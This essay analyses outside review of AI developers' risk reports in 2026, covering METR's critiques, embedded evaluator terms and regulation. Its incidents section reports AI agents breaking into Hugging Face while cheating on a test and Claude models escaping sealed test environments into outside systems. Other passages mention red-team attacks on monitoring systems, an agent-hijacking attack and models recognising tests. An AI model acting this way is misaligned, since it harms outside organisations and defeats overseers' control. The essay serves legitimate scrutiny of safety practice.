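Anthropic's February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a "very low" risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material from the company and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

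METR (2026) explains in its May 8 summary that the survey had too few participants, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Most importantly, the argument left out the possibility that models would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with the rating anyway, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It wrote a second version of its review after seeing the changes Anthropic planned to make, and still found the support for the rating inadequate.

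METR's reasons for agreeing with the rating are more useful than the endorsement itself, because developers reuse their arguments for later models and not all of METR's reasons apply to those models. For example, the lack of public reports is no evidence about a model that only the company's staff can use.

The August report covered events up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company's best task-based tests could no longer show further progress because models scored too close to the top.

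From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the result, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

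This supports METR's criticism in May, because the company's researchers were still mostly using models as assistants. However, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which was AI doubling the pace of research. If research runs at twice its old pace and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just short of a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 times at the ends of METR's range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's admission came five days after METR's report, but it was based on expectations about future models, so METR's finding may not have prompted it.

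The August judgement probably became outdated rather than being wrong from the start. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's analysis covered three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Reviews also take time. METR published its reviews of two chapters of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

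Outsiders can't check much of the November finding. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

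That is a serious reason, since a faster race might increase the danger that METR was studying. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. Letting METR publish this is therefore weaker evidence of METR's freedom than letting it report a broken safeguard would be.

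### Reviews at other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR made this assessment itself instead of grading one that a company had written. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore put more weight on the published evidence in this report than on that in the November one.

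The most detailed public criticism of Google DeepMind's risk assessments is still the review of its scheming case by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues. They couldn't establish from outside whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment, but an embedded reviewer could have asked the company directly.

Government institutes also test models, under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse.

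Tests like these are useful for settling narrow questions, because an attack either works or it doesn't. They are much less useful for judging whether an overall rating of "low" is right, although a rating that relies on a safeguard should change when someone breaks the safeguard.

METR's website lists two exercises that tested developers' monitoring systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several. Two exercises are a small sample, but they suggest that a developer should expect its monitoring to have flaws until outsiders have had a proper chance to look for them.

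### Who gets access, and who can publish?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Working out the details took longer, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

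Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, METR's six staff see roughly what the company's risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

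Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company, rather than METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models.

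OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The Apollo agreement gives six people four months inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can publish from the best source of information about its failures, so any refusal Apollo reports deserves close attention.

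Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed. The magazine has a stake because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but anyone can compare the pledge with the published terms.

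### What the promises and laws require

These arrangements rest on contracts and promises, and the existing laws mostly require developers to disclose what they have done.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | February 2026 | Company policy, which Anthropic can change | Anthropic will "work towards" public external review of its risk reports |
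| Pledges by Amodei and Altman | September 12, 2026 | Public promises | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
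| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Binding | No required audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Binding | Published safety plans and incident reports, without a required audit |

The European code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. A developer that signs it must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do this work.

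Anthropic's policy shows that a promise made in good faith can still be weak. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, may request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. METR's reviews of that report took place by agreement with the company instead.

The signatories of the White House accord promised to have outsiders assess their safety practices, but the accord doesn't improve the science of evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

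### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into the real systems of outside organisations, in cases going back to April. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they can't settle whether the risk of one was "very low", but they are evidence about the narrower claims that the ratings depended on.

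OpenAI's published ratings were mainly about capability. In February the company had for the first time treated a new model as "High" in cybersecurity, which means roughly that it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The break-in was consistent with that rating, but the rating did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would attack a company that nobody had asked them to attack. By running the test as it did, OpenAI also wrongly assumed that its safeguards would contain the agents.

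Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and Mother Jones reports that they first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. Their account should therefore carry less weight than one based on months of investigation. In September OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level higher. That rating also describes what the model can do. Apollo's assessment comes closer to what was missing, because it will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether they have tried to do so in internal use, and whether anyone would notice.

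California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested this claim. If it is even roughly right, such incidents are common enough for assessors to forecast how many will occur in the next six months, and people could then score those forecasts.

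Anthropic's case is harder to judge because its ratings did cover the chance that a model would act on its own against people's wishes. The company repeated its "very low" rating in June, after the first of its breaches but before it had disclosed any. This reflects poorly on the June rating whether the company hadn't yet noticed the breaches or had noticed them and didn't think they warranted a change.

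A warning in Anthropic's April update has held up better. The company admitted that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The models involved in the breaches included a more capable one, Mythos 5.

Suppose a reader was 80% sure in June that the risk of catastrophe was very low. She might think breaches like these had a 30% chance of happening if the risk was very low, and an 80% chance if it was higher. Learning of them should then lower her confidence to 60%. She would still be right to think the risk was probably very low, but a 40% chance of a higher risk is a lot of doubt when the risk is of catastrophe.

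Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk, to "low", in August and cited the cybersecurity incidents. METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Nobody can say whether the change in rating was large enough, because neither "low" nor the earlier rating has a probability attached.

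People also disagreed about the cause. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they broke into them. Some models may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. If so, they were confused rather than hostile, which matters for predicting what they would do elsewhere.

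The confusion would also make other test results harder to interpret. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse than usual, if it thinks nothing in the test is real.

The February rating for known chemical and biological weapons was the most clearly wrong of the earlier judgements, and the classifier gap undermined it without any break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

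The headline ratings have mostly stood, even though several of the beliefs behind them did not hold up. This is what one would expect if the ratings concern very rare events. It is also a reason to judge a developer by its specific claims about filters, monitoring and test environments. Those claims can be shown to be wrong within months, so a record of failures will build up long before anyone can tell whether a rating of "low" was right.

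### When models do the rating

Developers increasingly use their own models to produce the numbers in these assessments. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

Some of the 26% could be grading error. If a grader recognises 95% of the tasks that Claude really leads, but also wrongly counts 10% of the others, a reported share of 26% means a true share of about 19%. If it wrongly counts 20% of the others, the true share is only 8%. A grader that wrongly counted 10% in February would have reported a share of at least about 10% that month, but the reported share was less than 1%. So if the same grader rated similar tasks in both months, a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise. If Anthropic had switched to a newer, more generous grader,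 the comparison would be much less useful.

People aren't always better than outsiders at judging their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

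Outside investigators also depend on AI. The team that examined the Hugging Face incident had too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. It described the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

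Their candour helps readers see which findings to doubt. A claim that the agents did a particular thing can be secure if a person has read the relevant transcript, but a claim that they never did it also depends on every transcript that only an AI system read. A model may also share blind spots with the models it examines, so a second AI grader from the same developer adds less than a person who checks a random sample.

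### Is review maturing, or do developers still control it?

There is good evidence that review is improving. In October 2025 a reviewer commented on one pilot report. In May 2026 METR publicly called an argument inadequate. In October six METR staff received access much like an employee's, as Amodei had pledged in September. Anthropic's risk ratings have risen, against its commercial interest, and it disclosed the classifier gap itself. Readers have also had some influence. When critics objected that the April update sounded too confident about fixing future models' alignment problems, Anthropic narrowed the sentence to failures it had already identified.

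Developers choose the reviewers and most of the questions, which can make the results very misleading even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose two of a company's ten areas of risk contain a serious problem, and outsiders have time to examine three. If they pick three at random, they have a 53% chance of examining at least one of the problem areas. If the company knows where the problems are and steers the reviewers elsewhere, the chance is zero, and the public sees three honest, favourable reports.

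Before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, reviewers will learn less from them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports Robinson as saying that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough.

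Reviews have improved, but almost entirely in how much a chosen reviewer can see. Progress on who chooses the reviewer has been much slower, and it matters more for problems that a developer would prefer to keep quiet or hasn't thought of. Anthropic could easily test its own arrangements, because its Trust can already request a review of the next risk report and could let the reviewers pick the chapter.
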